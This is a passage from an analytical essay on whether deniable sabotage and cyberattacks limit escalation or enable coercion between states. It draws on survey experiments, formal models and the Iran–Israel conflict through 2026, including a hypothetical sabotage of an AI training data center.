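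After a cyberattack, 40.7% chose a response classed as escalation, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. This gap counts against the idea that deniable attacks are safe, but much of it comes from the starting point. An armed attack by the Iranian army is already near the top of the list, leaving little room to go higher, while almost any military response to a cyberattack by insurgents could count as escalation.

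Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with what random choices would have produced. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54% escalated, compared with the 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with the 29% expected by chance. Deniability still made escalation more likely, but the 11-point difference from chance after the cyberattack indicates the size of this effect better than the headline figures do.

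The escalation was also milder when the Iranian-sponsored group carried out the attack. Only 7% of cadets then wanted to use physical force against Iran, compared with 27% when the Iranian army was the attacker. Most cadets thought the group's ties to Iran were strong, but they still preferred to hit the group itself. Several explained that doing nothing would invite another attack and that attacking Iran could start a war.

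However, the cadets did not treat the line between cyberattacks and physical force as a firebreak. About a third answered a cyberattack with physical force, while only 12% answered an armed attack with a cyberattack. The cyberattack in the scenario killed or wounded 12 people, which helps explain this result. Real cyberattacks rarely hurt anyone, and one that only broke machines would probably have provoked fewer cadets. But sabotage that accidentally hurts a plant's staff might get much the same response.

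### Whether cyberattacks replace force

A deniable attack can limit a conflict by replacing a bombing raid. The clearest recent example is from June 2019, when the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers and Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because he was concerned they might kill about 150 people. According to Healey and Jervis, he allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, correctly expecting that Iran would not respond with violence.

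However, Trump might have cancelled the strikes even without a cyberattack to offer in their place. The calm also did not last. In January 2020, after Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq.

Broader studies find that cyberattacks tend to stay small. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected data on cyber incidents between rival states and found that rivals responded mostly to low-level incidents, and in kind. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reported a survey experiment in which 800 people advised on a cyber crisis. About 52% chose de-escalation, 30% a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% a more aggressive option. This suggests that people are cautious about cyber conflict, but it cannot show that they would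 otherwise have chosen to bomb.

If cyberattacks regularly replaced force, fighting should fall when cyberattacks increase. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov looked for a connection in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), using data from the wars in Ukraine and Syria. They found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and that hackers struggled even to respond to battlefield events. Because these wars were already in progress, the result is only limited evidence about whether a cyberattack can prevent a war from starting.

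Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, questions how the idea of substitution took hold. In this account, scholars retold the story of Stuxnet as a third option between bombing and diplomacy, and governments then invested in the weapons that the story made look useful. The argument is a fair reason for caution about substitution, though it does not prove the idea false. Much of the confidence in substitution comes from one operation, and most accounts of that operation's purpose come from American officials who thought well of it.

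### The price of staying hidden

The limits that keep covert operations from starting wars also keep them from achieving much. A bigger operation needs more people, equipment and access, each of which makes discovery more likely.

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) gives the longest record of how this works in practice. She counted more than 60 covert American attempts to replace or install foreign governments during the Cold War, including through rigged elections, coups and arms for rebels. Only about 40% brought Washington's favored side to power. That rate does not carry over to sabotage, because toppling a government is much harder than breaking its centrifuges. American leaders kept approving covert regime change despite the poor results, partly because they thought secrecy would limit the damage from failure.

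In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argued that anyone who infiltrates a rival's systems has to trade off speed, intensity and control. An attacker that hurries has less time to learn the system, so it does less damage or makes mistakes. One that wants to do more damage needs longer to prepare and risks unintended effects. Maschmeyer concluded that most cyber operations would be "too slow, too low in intensity, or too unreliable" to be of much strategic use. He later added secrecy as a fourth quality that competes with the others.

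Stuxnet followed this pattern. Its carefully controlled first version did little visible harm, while the 2009 version spread more easily and exposed the operation. In 2021, saboteurs used explosives at Natanz and did more damage in a day, but Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60%.

Jason Healey accepts that these trade-offs are real but thinks Maschmeyer concludes too much from them. He thinks cyber operations have looked weak because states have been unwilling to take bigger risks, and that attackers can also hit many systems at once or wear down a victim with repeated attacks. If he is right, operations could become more effective as governments grow more reckless, but they would also lose much of the restraint that made them attractive.

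Russia's recent sabotage campaign in Europe illustrates the trade-off. *Toward Credible Deterrence of Russia's Shadow War* (Greene, 2026) describes attacks on infrastructure, aviation and energy systems that the perpetrators rarely claim and that have almost never drawn decisive retaliation. The secrecy has worked to limit escalation, though European governments also have to consider Russia's nuclear weapons when deciding how to respond. But Rovner and colleagues find that the sabotage has not reduced Western support for Ukraine, because it does tiny damage compared with the war itself.

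This is why Rovner and colleagues argue that sabotage works mainly by helping other tools. It can make sanctions harder to evade, as when the CIA allegedly sabotaged British Leyland buses on their way to Cuba in the 1960s to enforce the American embargo. It can also help an invading army. In September 2024, Israel almost certainly carried out the operation that blew up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers in Lebanon and killed at least 12 people. The attack wrecked Hezbollah's communications, and Israel invaded soon afterward, though some observers had taken the attack for an alternative to an invasion.

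The finding is a problem for anyone who recommends sabotage as a way to avoid war. If sabotage achieves little alone, a government that uses it will need something else to achieve its aim, which may be sanctions, negotiations or bombs. A victim that discovers the sabotage cannot easily tell which to expect. Rovner and colleagues leave open whether sabotage causes escalation or releases tension, and say researchers have only begun to work out when it does either.

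### Operations and wars that nobody can count

Comparing how often covert and open attacks led to war would be a misleading test of whether secrecy limits escalation, because governments do not choose their methods at random. Bloch and McManus point out that leaders are most likely to deny an attack when they expect a denial to prevent escalation, which makes denials look more effective than they are.

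A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose cautious governments retaliate after 10% of attacks and aggressive ones after 50%, whether or not the attack is secret. Attackers use sabotage 100 times, 90 of them against cautious governments, and air strikes 100 times, 90 of them against aggressive ones. Sabotage then leads to retaliation 14 times (9 + 5) and air strikes 46 times (1 + 45). Sabotage looks more than three times as safe, but only because it was used mostly against cautious governments. Experiments avoid this error by assigning the denial at random, but their respondents do not face the consequences of a war.

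Studies of covert action leave out operations that were never discovered, and Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge that some have stayed secret precisely because they worked. Fast16 corrupted weapons simulations from about 2005, but nobody outside the operation could explain it until 2026, so earlier studies of sabotage left it out. Such omissions probably make covert attacks look more likely to provoke retaliation than they are, since a victim that never finds an attack does not retaliate for it.

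Hidden retaliation distorts the record in the opposite direction. The best evidence that Iran attacked American banks in revenge for sabotage is the leaked NSA paper. Without the leak, a researcher might have recorded the sabotage as having no consequences. Dan Reiter, who also reviewed Carson's book, warns that the evidence is likely to be thinnest for small operations, recent ones and those of authoritarian governments.

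Wars that did not happen leave even less to study. To know that secrecy prevented one, a historian would need evidence that leaders wanted to escalate, or feared that others would force them to, but held back because the public did not know what had happened. That evidence is in government archives. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that the Soviet role in Korea became known in the early 1990s, about 40 years after the fighting ended, through newly opened Soviet archives and interviews with former pilots. The Iranian and Israeli records of the past two decades are still closed.

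## Whether a hidden attack can carry a credible threat

A government that sabotages a rival's program usually wants the rival to give the program up, since otherwise engineers will repair the damage and the saboteur will have to attack again. Getting the rival to give up takes a threat, and a threat works only if the rival understands it. Secrecy may help keep a conflict small, but it also hides what the rival would need to know to comply.

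### What the target has to know

In Thomas Schelling's account of coercion, the target must know who is punishing it and for which action, and must believe that the punishment will end if it complies. Vićić and colleagues observe that covert action, almost by definition, does not meet these conditions.

The imaginary attack on Southland's data center shows why hidden attacks are hard to use as credible threats. While the damage looks like the result of faulty chips, the company does not know that anyone is punishing it. Once an engineer finds the altered software, Southland still has to guess whether the attacker objects to the AI model, the company's military contracts or something unrelated. Even if Southland identifies Northland as the attacker and guesses its demand, Northland cannot promise to stop the attacks while denying them.

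Borghard and Lonergan applied this reasoning to cyberattacks in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017). According to Vićić and colleagues, they largely concluded that coercion is less likely to work in cyberspace because cyberattacks do not meet the usual conditions for it. Gomez's *Coercion and Cyberspace* (2018) also finds that cyberspace hinders successful coercion, even though it favors the offense.

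Even when a threat is open, the target may doubt the promise to stop. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites studies in which American threats succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how the researchers counted. He blames what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise to hold back less so. A target may expect punishment even if it complies, because its enemy has other demands, other enemies can punish it too, or a concession would reveal something that invites further threats.

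Secrecy makes each of these fears worse. Southland cannot see the full list of Northland's demands. It may give in to Northland and then find that a third country was responsible for the sabotage. If the training run was secret, halting it would confirm that it existed.

Pauly recommends that governments separate their demands, restrain allies who might spoil a deal and show the target what they already know. A hidden saboteur can do little of this without revealing itself. Iran's experience fits his argument. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed years after his weapons program had stopped, and the 2021 explosion at Natanz came during talks, so it seemed that compliance would not have prevented either attack. But the earlier killings reportedly stopped during negotiations.

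Targets do not need to be certain that giving in will spare them. Pauly notes that they will accept a larger risk of being punished anyway if the threatened punishment is severe. But sabotage small enough to stay hidden seldom threatens anything that severe.

### Telling the target and nobody else

A saboteur could reveal itself to the victim while staying hidden from everyone else. War on the Rocks calls this private acknowledgment, and says attackers can do it by leaving signatures in their work or quietly alerting the victim. An ambassador could then explain what the attack was for and what would prevent another. But the victim could publish the confession.

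The article *Can you have it both ways* examines how a target can be sure enough who attacked it to get the message, while others remain too unsure to blame the attacker. One answer it draws from recent research is that the target has evidence others lack. For example, Southland's engineers can examine altered software that foreign newspapers don't have.

According to *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, people exaggerate the problem of anonymity because they confuse an attacker's identity with its interests. A coercive attack has to advance some cause, and a victim that recognizes the cause has useful information even if it cannot trace the computer behind the attack. France had this kind of information after the explosion at La Seyne.

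This argument applies only to attackers that want a concession. War on the Rocks notes that attackers are least likely to claim credit when they do not need the target to comply, and a saboteur that only wants to delay a program does not need compliance. A victim that hears nothing therefore cannot tell whether it missed a demand or none was made.

Some evidence also suggests that people resist anonymous pressure. In an article for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon report that people are less likely to favor complying with an attacker's demands when nobody has claimed the attack. Their examples include the drone attack on the Kremlin and the sabotage of the Nord Stream pipelines. This is indirect evidence about governments, since members of the public do not decide whether to close a nuclear plant. Bloch and McManus found that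 a believable denial also reduced support for retaliation. Together, the two results suggest that doubt about the attacker makes people less eager both to retaliate and to comply.

A government can state its demand openly and hide only the sabotage, but open hostility helps outsiders guess who is responsible, so a clearer demand makes the attack harder to deny. Soon after President Eisenhower took steps that drew attention to his quarrel with Cuba, the *New York Times* began reporting speculation that the CIA was training an invasion force (Joseph and Malis 2026, *Cover Stories*).

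### Secret acts as signals of resolve

Most scholars have treated secrecy as an alternative to signaling. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert acts can show a government's determination to its rivals, because they share a basic understanding of what such acts mean. They cite President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an attempt to convey intentions and coerce an enemy.

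A signal of determination is believable if a state that lacked determination would not send it. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, describes three reasons Carson and Yarhi-Milo give for believing a secret signal: the sponsor spends money and equipment it cannot recover, it risks escalation by the rival, and its leaders risk trouble at home if domestic opponents of the operation learn of it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo find evidence for these mechanisms in Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War.

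O'Rourke finds the case studies persuasive but points out that covert action usually costs less and risks less than open action, so a rival could read it as a sign of weakness. By her count, covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War outnumbered open ones eleven to one. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed but did not care enough about the outcome to send troops.

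Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that the meaning of a covert act depends on the leader's alternatives. If a leader plainly cannot use open force, the rival will compare the covert act with doing nothing, and the leader will look determined. O'Rourke replies that it is hard to tell when a leader really cannot use open force and when the leader merely has strong reasons to avoid it. She also finds some of the cases circular, because a covert intervention seems to communicate mainly that the state was willing to intervene covertly.

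Her objection matters a great deal for sabotage. A government that sabotages a civilian program because bombing it would look disproportionate shows that it cares enough to act, but it gives the rival no reason to think it will bomb later and may even suggest that it won't. Sukin and Hedgecock similarly write that deniable attacks can signal a state's interests but often do little on their own to deter or coerce. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument also requires the rival to notice the operation. Washington could see Soviet arms arriving in Angola, but Iran's engineers could not take Stuxnet as a signal while they thought their rotors were faulty.

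Secrecy can help coercion in one way, by making it less humiliating to give in. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, uses Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic as an example of deniable attacks that invite the victim to adjust its behavior discreetly. A government that has received no public threat does not have to back down publicly. This works best when the concession can also be hidden. A company can postpone a training run without telling anyone, whereas inspectors would notice the closure of an enrichment plant. But the saboteur may not see a hidden concession either, and may attack again.

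### Learning from a pattern of attacks

A target might learn which of its actions are being punished without learning who is responsible. In the working paper *Unattributable Coercion* (2025), Michael Joseph models a state with several possible attackers, none of whom it can identify. According to Vićić and colleagues, the state changes its behavior once it recognizes that attacks consistently follow certain actions. They compare this to Pavlov's dog learning to associate a sound with food.

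A target could come to suspect sabotage after only a few failures. Suppose that large training runs in Southland normally fail 20% of the time, but would fail 90% of the time if someone were sabotaging them. Southland starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of sabotage, or odds of 1 to 9. Each failure multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). After three failures in a row, the odds are about 10 to 1, and Southland is 91% sure that someone is attacking its large runs. If its small runs keep working, it can also guess that giving up large runs would make the attacks stop.

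Southland can learn which runs will provoke an attack only if Northland is unusually consistent. If Northland misses some large runs because it lacks access, or damages a small one by mistake, Southland may draw the wrong conclusion or none. If there are several attackers, one may continue after the others are satisfied. Nuclear programs also have few comparable events to learn from, and their managers change many things at once. Even a target that has learned to expect attacks can spend money on security instead of giving in.

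### Sabotage that makes a target doubt itself

Vićić and colleagues propose a way to coerce a target through sabotage it never discovers. Their model, prompted by Stuxnet, concerns sabotage that makes a project look less likely to succeed than it is, which they call clandestine distortion. The saboteur also openly threatens sanctions, so the target knows what to give up and what it will gain by doing so. The sabotage only has to make the target believe that the project is not worth the sanctions.

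A simplified example shows how a failed test changes the target's beliefs. Suppose a government thinks a new design has a 60% chance of being sound, and that a sound design fails the test 20% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. Out of 100 designs, 60 would be sound and 12 of those would fail, while 40 would be unsound and 32 of those would fail. Only 12 of the 44 failures would be sound designs, so a failure lowers the chance that the design is sound from 60% to about 27%.

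Now suppose the government believed before the test that there was a 50% chance of sabotage that would make any design fail. Of the 60 sound designs, 30 fail because of sabotage and 6 of the others fail anyway. Of the 40 unsound designs, 20 fail because of sabotage and 16 of the others fail anyway. Sound designs account for 36 of the 72 failures, so the government's confidence falls only to 50%. If it was certain of sabotage, its confidence stays at 60%, because sound and unsound designs would all fail.

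Whether the target government gives up depends on what it would lose by continuing. If success is worth 100 and the target would lose 40 to sanctions, the project is worth continuing only when its chance of success is above 40%. A government that trusts the test puts that chance at 27% and gives up, while one that suspects or expects sabotage carries on. Without sanctions, sabotage alone would not persuade the target to stop, because in this model it loses nothing by trying and even a 27% chance is worth pursuing.

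### When suspicion destroys the effect

In the model of Vićić and colleagues, the target sees a reading of its chance of success instead of a pass or a failure. An attack makes this reading equal to the true chance divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the distortion. The target does not know whether its rival is good at such attacks, and it assigns a probability p that the rival is not. It corrects for possible sabotage by multiplying the reading by p + (1 − p)(1 + γ).

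Suppose γ is 1, so an attack halves the reading. Suppose also that the target again gives up when it thinks its chance is below 40%. If nobody could distort readings, the target would give up whenever its true chance was below 40%. The table applies the model's formula to four levels of suspicion.

| Target's suspicion that its rival distorts readings | Gives up after an attack if its true chance is below | Gives up without an attack if its true chance is below |
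|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% | 27% |
| 90% | 42% | 21% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% |

When the target has little suspicion of sabotage, sabotage makes it abandon projects that would probably have succeeded. This benefit to the saboteur shrinks as suspicion grows. At 100% suspicion, the target gives up exactly when it would have if sabotage were impossible, so the saboteur's effort is wasted.

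The saboteur may still be unable to stop. Suppose the program's true chance of success is 30% and the target is certain it is being sabotaged. An attack makes the chance look like 15%, which the target doubles to 30%, and it gives up. Without an attack, the target sees 30%, doubles it to 60% and continues. The saboteur therefore has to keep attacking to get a result it would have had without attacking if nobody had thought it capable of sabotage. It would like to prove that it has given up the capability, but the target has no reason to believe it, because a capable state gains most when others think it harmless.

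States that cannot carry out such attacks also suffer if a target wrongly suspects them, because the target will blame its own failures on sabotage and hold out longer against their sanctions. Vićić and colleagues conclude that states should keep these capabilities secret and be very careful about pretending to have them. This advice is hard to reconcile with deterrence, and especially with MAIM, whose supporters want rivals to know about the threat in advance.

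The model probably overstates the benefit somewhat. It keeps the target's suspicion the same whatever reading the target sees, but a bad reading should make sabotage seem more likely. In the single-test example, the failure would raise suspicion from 50% to 69%, because 50 of the 72 failures involved sabotage. If every true chance was equally likely beforehand, the same correction would lower the 53% in the table to 48%, so sabotage would help by 8 percentage points instead of 13.

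The finding also requires the target to be unsure whether its results have been distorted. Sabotage must therefore be worthwhile for a capable rival but not for an incapable one. If both would attack, or neither would, the target knows how to interpret its results, and the rival gains nothing by distorting them.

### Iran and North Korea as tests of the model

Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet made Iran more willing to negotiate by undermining its confidence in its scientists. They argue that by the time the malware became known, the talks had enough momentum to continue. This is doubtful because Iran made its main concessions between 2013 and 2015, when it knew about the sabotage and, according to the model, should have been correcting for it. Its output of enriched uranium had also been growing, which gave its leaders a reason for confidence that Stuxnet did not falsify.

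Iran's later behavior is better evidence that sabotage is harder to pass off as an accident once the target suspects it. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel. Israel's defense minister, Benny Gantz, replied that "not every event that happens in Iran is necessarily related to us". After the 2021 attack, Foreign Minister Zarif told lawmakers that it would strengthen Iran's position in the talks. Iranian officials were now blaming Israel for failures, whereas a decade earlier they had fired their own scientists.

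North Korea is a weaker test case, because experts disagree about whether the United States seriously tried to sabotage its missiles. Only one of eight early tests in one missile program succeeded, and Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage. He still treated his scientists well, building them luxury apartments and giving one a piggyback ride, and the missile program continued. A leader who suspected sabotage might behave this way, but so might one who was simply patient with a difficult technology.

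The model also conflicts with Joseph's. Distortion works while the target blames itself, but the target can learn from a pattern of attacks only once it realizes that someone is attacking. A saboteur that wants to use both has to discourage the target first and let it discover the attacks later, and cannot easily return to distortion afterward.

### A capability that is lost once seen

A saboteur that threatens future attacks must still be able to carry them out, and malware may stop working after its first use. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when to use such a capability. The capability's stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if used now, and its persistence is the chance that it will still work then if left unused. In the model, the attacker knows the current stakes but can only estimate future ones.

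The best policy is to choose a threshold and attack whenever the stakes reach it. If q is the probability that they do in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do, the value of the capability is

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

where S is stealth, P is persistence and w discounts future gains. The first part covers years in which the attacker strikes and may keep the capability, and the second covers years in which it waits.

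Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, where the number rolled each year is the size of the stakes and w is 0.9. If persistence is 80% and stealth is only 10%, the attacker should wait for a 3 or higher, because it will probably get only one use. If stealth is also 80%, it should attack on any roll, because holding back doesn't make the capability more likely to survive. Waiting helps most when the capability would last if unused but be lost if used, and when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. If the stakes double with each face of the die (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), then at 80% persistence and 40% stealth the best threshold rises from the third face to the fourth.

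"Timing of Cyber Conflict" classifies Stuxnet as having good stealth and poor persistence, and says that its model correctly predicts Stuxnet's early use. The stealth is easy to accept, but the paper infers the poor persistence from Stuxnet's reliance on four unknown software flaws. It also reports that researchers independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws in two popular browsers over three years. If Stuxnet's flaws were similar, and the risks independent, the chance of all four going unnoticed for that long would have been above 80% (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Changes at the plant were probably a greater threat to Stuxnet's persistence, since rearranging the cascades was enough to disable the first version.

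It is hard to threaten someone with covert sabotage. An air force can display its bombers without making them less useful, but a government that describes how it would get into a company's data center has told the company what to fix. It can only make a vague threat and hope that the target believes it. Its promise to hold back if the target complies is also less credible if it will soon lose its access, because it then has a reason to attack anyway, and the target may realize this.

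Some attackers do not mind being seen. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran rushed the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. The company noticed quickly and finished cleaning up within four days, so the attack was poor sabotage, but it sent a clearer signal than a stealthier attack would have.

### Deterrence when the victim may blame the wrong country

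A government may also hope to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender may see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong party. It gains from punishing the guilty and loses from punishing the innocent, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt. The defender makes its threat openly, unlike the saboteur in the distortion model.

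Their main finding is that one aggressive attacker makes all the others bolder. Suppose Southland retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked, and it finds clues that are four times as likely if Eastland attacked as if Northland did. If the two countries attack equally often, Southland is 80% sure that Eastland is guilty and retaliates. If Northland starts attacking four times as often as Eastland, Southland is only 50% sure from the same clues. Eastland can now attack without being punished, even though its own methods haven't changed.

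Attackers sometimes exploit this. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was already notorious for hacking.

Better investigation usually helps the defender but can backfire. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify. Detecting more attacks whose culprits remain unclear can weaken it, and so can pursuing too much certainty. In a hypothetical case, 100 alarms point to Eastland, 80 of them correctly. Southland is 80% sure each time and retaliates after all of them. A new forensic method then proves Eastland's guilt in 40 cases. Eastland is responsible for only 40 of the other 60, so Southland is 67% sure in those cases and does not retaliate. Eastland now escapes punishment for half of its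 attacks, and it will attack more until the unclear cases are suspicious enough for Southland to retaliate again.

Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, but that it should not commit to hitting back harder every time. As Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News, the best policy is to "retaliate more after the clearest signals", because a government that retaliates more after every alarm will also do so after false ones. In 1998, while preparing for possible action against Iraq, the United States traced intrusions into its military computers to Abu Dhabi. It initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

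A government that openly threatens sabotage may be blamed for failures it did not cause. If Northland announces that it may attack foreign data centers, it becomes the obvious suspect whenever one breaks down, and Southland may punish it for an accident or for something Eastland did. This suspicion also weakens Northland's promise to leave Southland alone if it complies, because Southland's machines can still fail after Northland stops its sabotage.

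## Open attacks and weakened rules, 2024 to 2026

Between 2010 and 2021 Israel and Iran attacked each other many times and admitted almost none of it. In 2024 they began firing missiles at each other openly. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, and in February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran. Over the same period Israel started to claim responsibility for operations that it would once have kept silent about.

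### From silence to credit

On September 17, 2024, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded across Lebanon, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 37 people, including two children, and wounded about 3,000. Hezbollah had adopted pagers because it feared that Israel could track its mobile phones, and Israeli intelligence had used front companies to sell it devices with explosives hidden in the batteries. Former Mossad officers later told the American program *60 Minutes* that Hezbollah had bought the first walkie-talkies about ten years earlier. The operation stayed secret all that time, but once the devices exploded, nobody doubted that it was an attack, and few doubted that Israel was responsible.

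Israel said nothing at first. In November 2024 Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the pager attack, and the following February he gave President Trump a gold-plated pager. Israel has also become quicker to admit other operations.

| Operation | Date | What Israel admitted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Air raid on al-Kibar, Syria | September 2007 | Confirmed it in March 2018, after more than ten years |
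| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | November 2020 | Nothing official; a retired Mossad chief dropped hints in June 2021 |
| Killing in Tehran of Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas | July 2024 | Confirmed it in December 2024, after nearly five months |
| Exploding pagers | September 2024 | Confirmed it after about eight weeks |
| Killing of nuclear scientists | June 2025 | Claimed it at once |

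These are well-known cases, not a full list. Israel was also already at war with Hamas and Hezbollah in 2024, so it had less to lose by boasting. Even so, the last row shows a sharp break with the practice of the previous 15 years.

Israel and Iran exchanged fire twice in 2024, and Israel kept quiet only in the first exchange. On April 1, Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed two generals. Iran responded on April 13 with more than 300 drones and missiles, its first open attack on Israel from Iranian soil. Six days later, Israel hit an air-defense site near Isfahan without claiming the strike. Iranian officials played it down, and the exchange stopped there, much as Austin Carson's theory of secrecy would predict.

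On October 1, after Israel had killed Haniyeh and the leader of Hezbollah, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles. This time Israel announced its reply. Ben Taleblu (2025) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group hostile to Iran's government, writes in the review *The Shadow War* that the Israeli strike hit a site reportedly involved in undeclared nuclear weapons work. Iran promised to retaliate but did not. Because Iran held back even after Israel announced the strike, it is harder to argue that Israeli silence explains Iran's restraint in April. But by October Iran had lost air defenses and much of Hezbollah's strength, and it may have held back because it was weaker.

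### The killings of June 2025

Israel began attacking Iran before dawn on June 13, 2025, and part of the first wave struck apartment buildings in Tehran. Israel killed nine scientists and engineers in quick succession, according to *Strike on Iran* (2026), a documentary FRONTLINE made with the *Washington Post* and other investigators. In the whole operation, Israel is believed to have killed at least 14, including Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a car bomb in 2010.

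An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings told the *Post* that his side had studied about 100 scientists, picked the most valuable and traced each to a particular apartment. He said Israel had done everything possible to limit other deaths. But while the killers in 2010 had used bombs small enough to fix to a car door, the weapon that killed the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi hit with the force of roughly a 500-pound bomb. It wrecked seven floors of a building where many academics lived. A microbiologist three floors below lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson.

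The next day Netanyahu said that Israel had "taken out their senior technologists". In Georgia Tech's article on the killings, Jordan and Whitlark find it unusual that Israel claimed responsibility immediately and that it combined assassination with a military attack on the program's buildings. Because of the claim, surviving scientists did not have to infer who was responsible and why, as they had after the earlier bombings.

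Nobody has shown how much the deaths slowed Iran's program. The Israeli commander called them a major setback. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said they had "zero impact" because the victims were university lecturers. Both men had reason to exaggerate. Fourteen of the about 100 people Israel considered important died, a much heavier loss than the five deaths spread over the previous decade. But the victims were mostly older, and Iran had spent at least a decade training their successors.

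The United States joined on the tenth day. It dropped 12 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Israel had already cut the power at Natanz, which can destroy spinning centrifuges. Saboteurs had also attacked the plant's power supply, from inside, in April 2021.

### The war of 2026 and what is left of the program

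On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported regular activity that it could not explain at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). American and Israeli forces attacked Iran the next day and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in their opening strikes. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June, but the nuclear program remained a main point of dispute. By late July, the two countries had been fighting for ten days in a row. In early December, talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and both sides were still exchanging strikes at a lower level than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

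The open strikes of June 2025 broke far more machinery than sabotage had. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges at the time of Stuxnet, while the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000, according to an estimate by David Albright's institute reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The strikes also destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. In late October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Sky News Arabia's *غروسي* (2026).

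The 2026 campaign concentrated on weaponization, which means turning enriched uranium into a usable device. Albright's institute counted between nine and 12 sites linked to that work among the targets (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). Before June 2025, intelligence assessments held that Iran could probably build a bomb in less than six months. By May 2026 the institute rated Iran's chances of building one as low even over one to two years, but American intelligence had reportedly concluded that the timeline was not much longer than before. The institute relies heavily on satellite images, which show ruined buildings clearly but provide little evidence of what Iran moved out of them beforehand.

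The largest unknown is Iran's enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) explains that the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% is an estimate for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs, at 42 kilograms each. The agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is. As the strikes started, Iran told the agency that it had adopted "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Albright's institute believes most of the stockpile is in tunnels near Isfahan and Natanz.

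Inspectors have also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the following day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Grossi said at the agency's November board meeting that inspectors had spent the last quarter at only one site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). FRONTLINE's investigators also found that Iran was fortifying Pickaxe Mountain, a complex deeper than any site bombed in 2025. Iran says the complex is for assembling centrifuges.

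During the Stuxnet years, inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months. Iran can now enrich much less uranium than it could then, if it can enrich any, but nobody outside the country can say what it still has.

### Whether sabotage delayed the war or prepared it

The timing suggests that the 2015 agreement with Iran held off this war at least as much as sabotage did. Fifteen years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the first open attack on Iran's nuclear plants, but the attackers did not keep up the sabotage throughout. The killings reportedly stopped in 2013, and the calmest years were those of the negotiations and the agreement. A defender of the covert campaign can still argue from the 15-year gap that it postponed the war, since George W. Bush and Barack Obama both used sabotage as an alternative to bombing.

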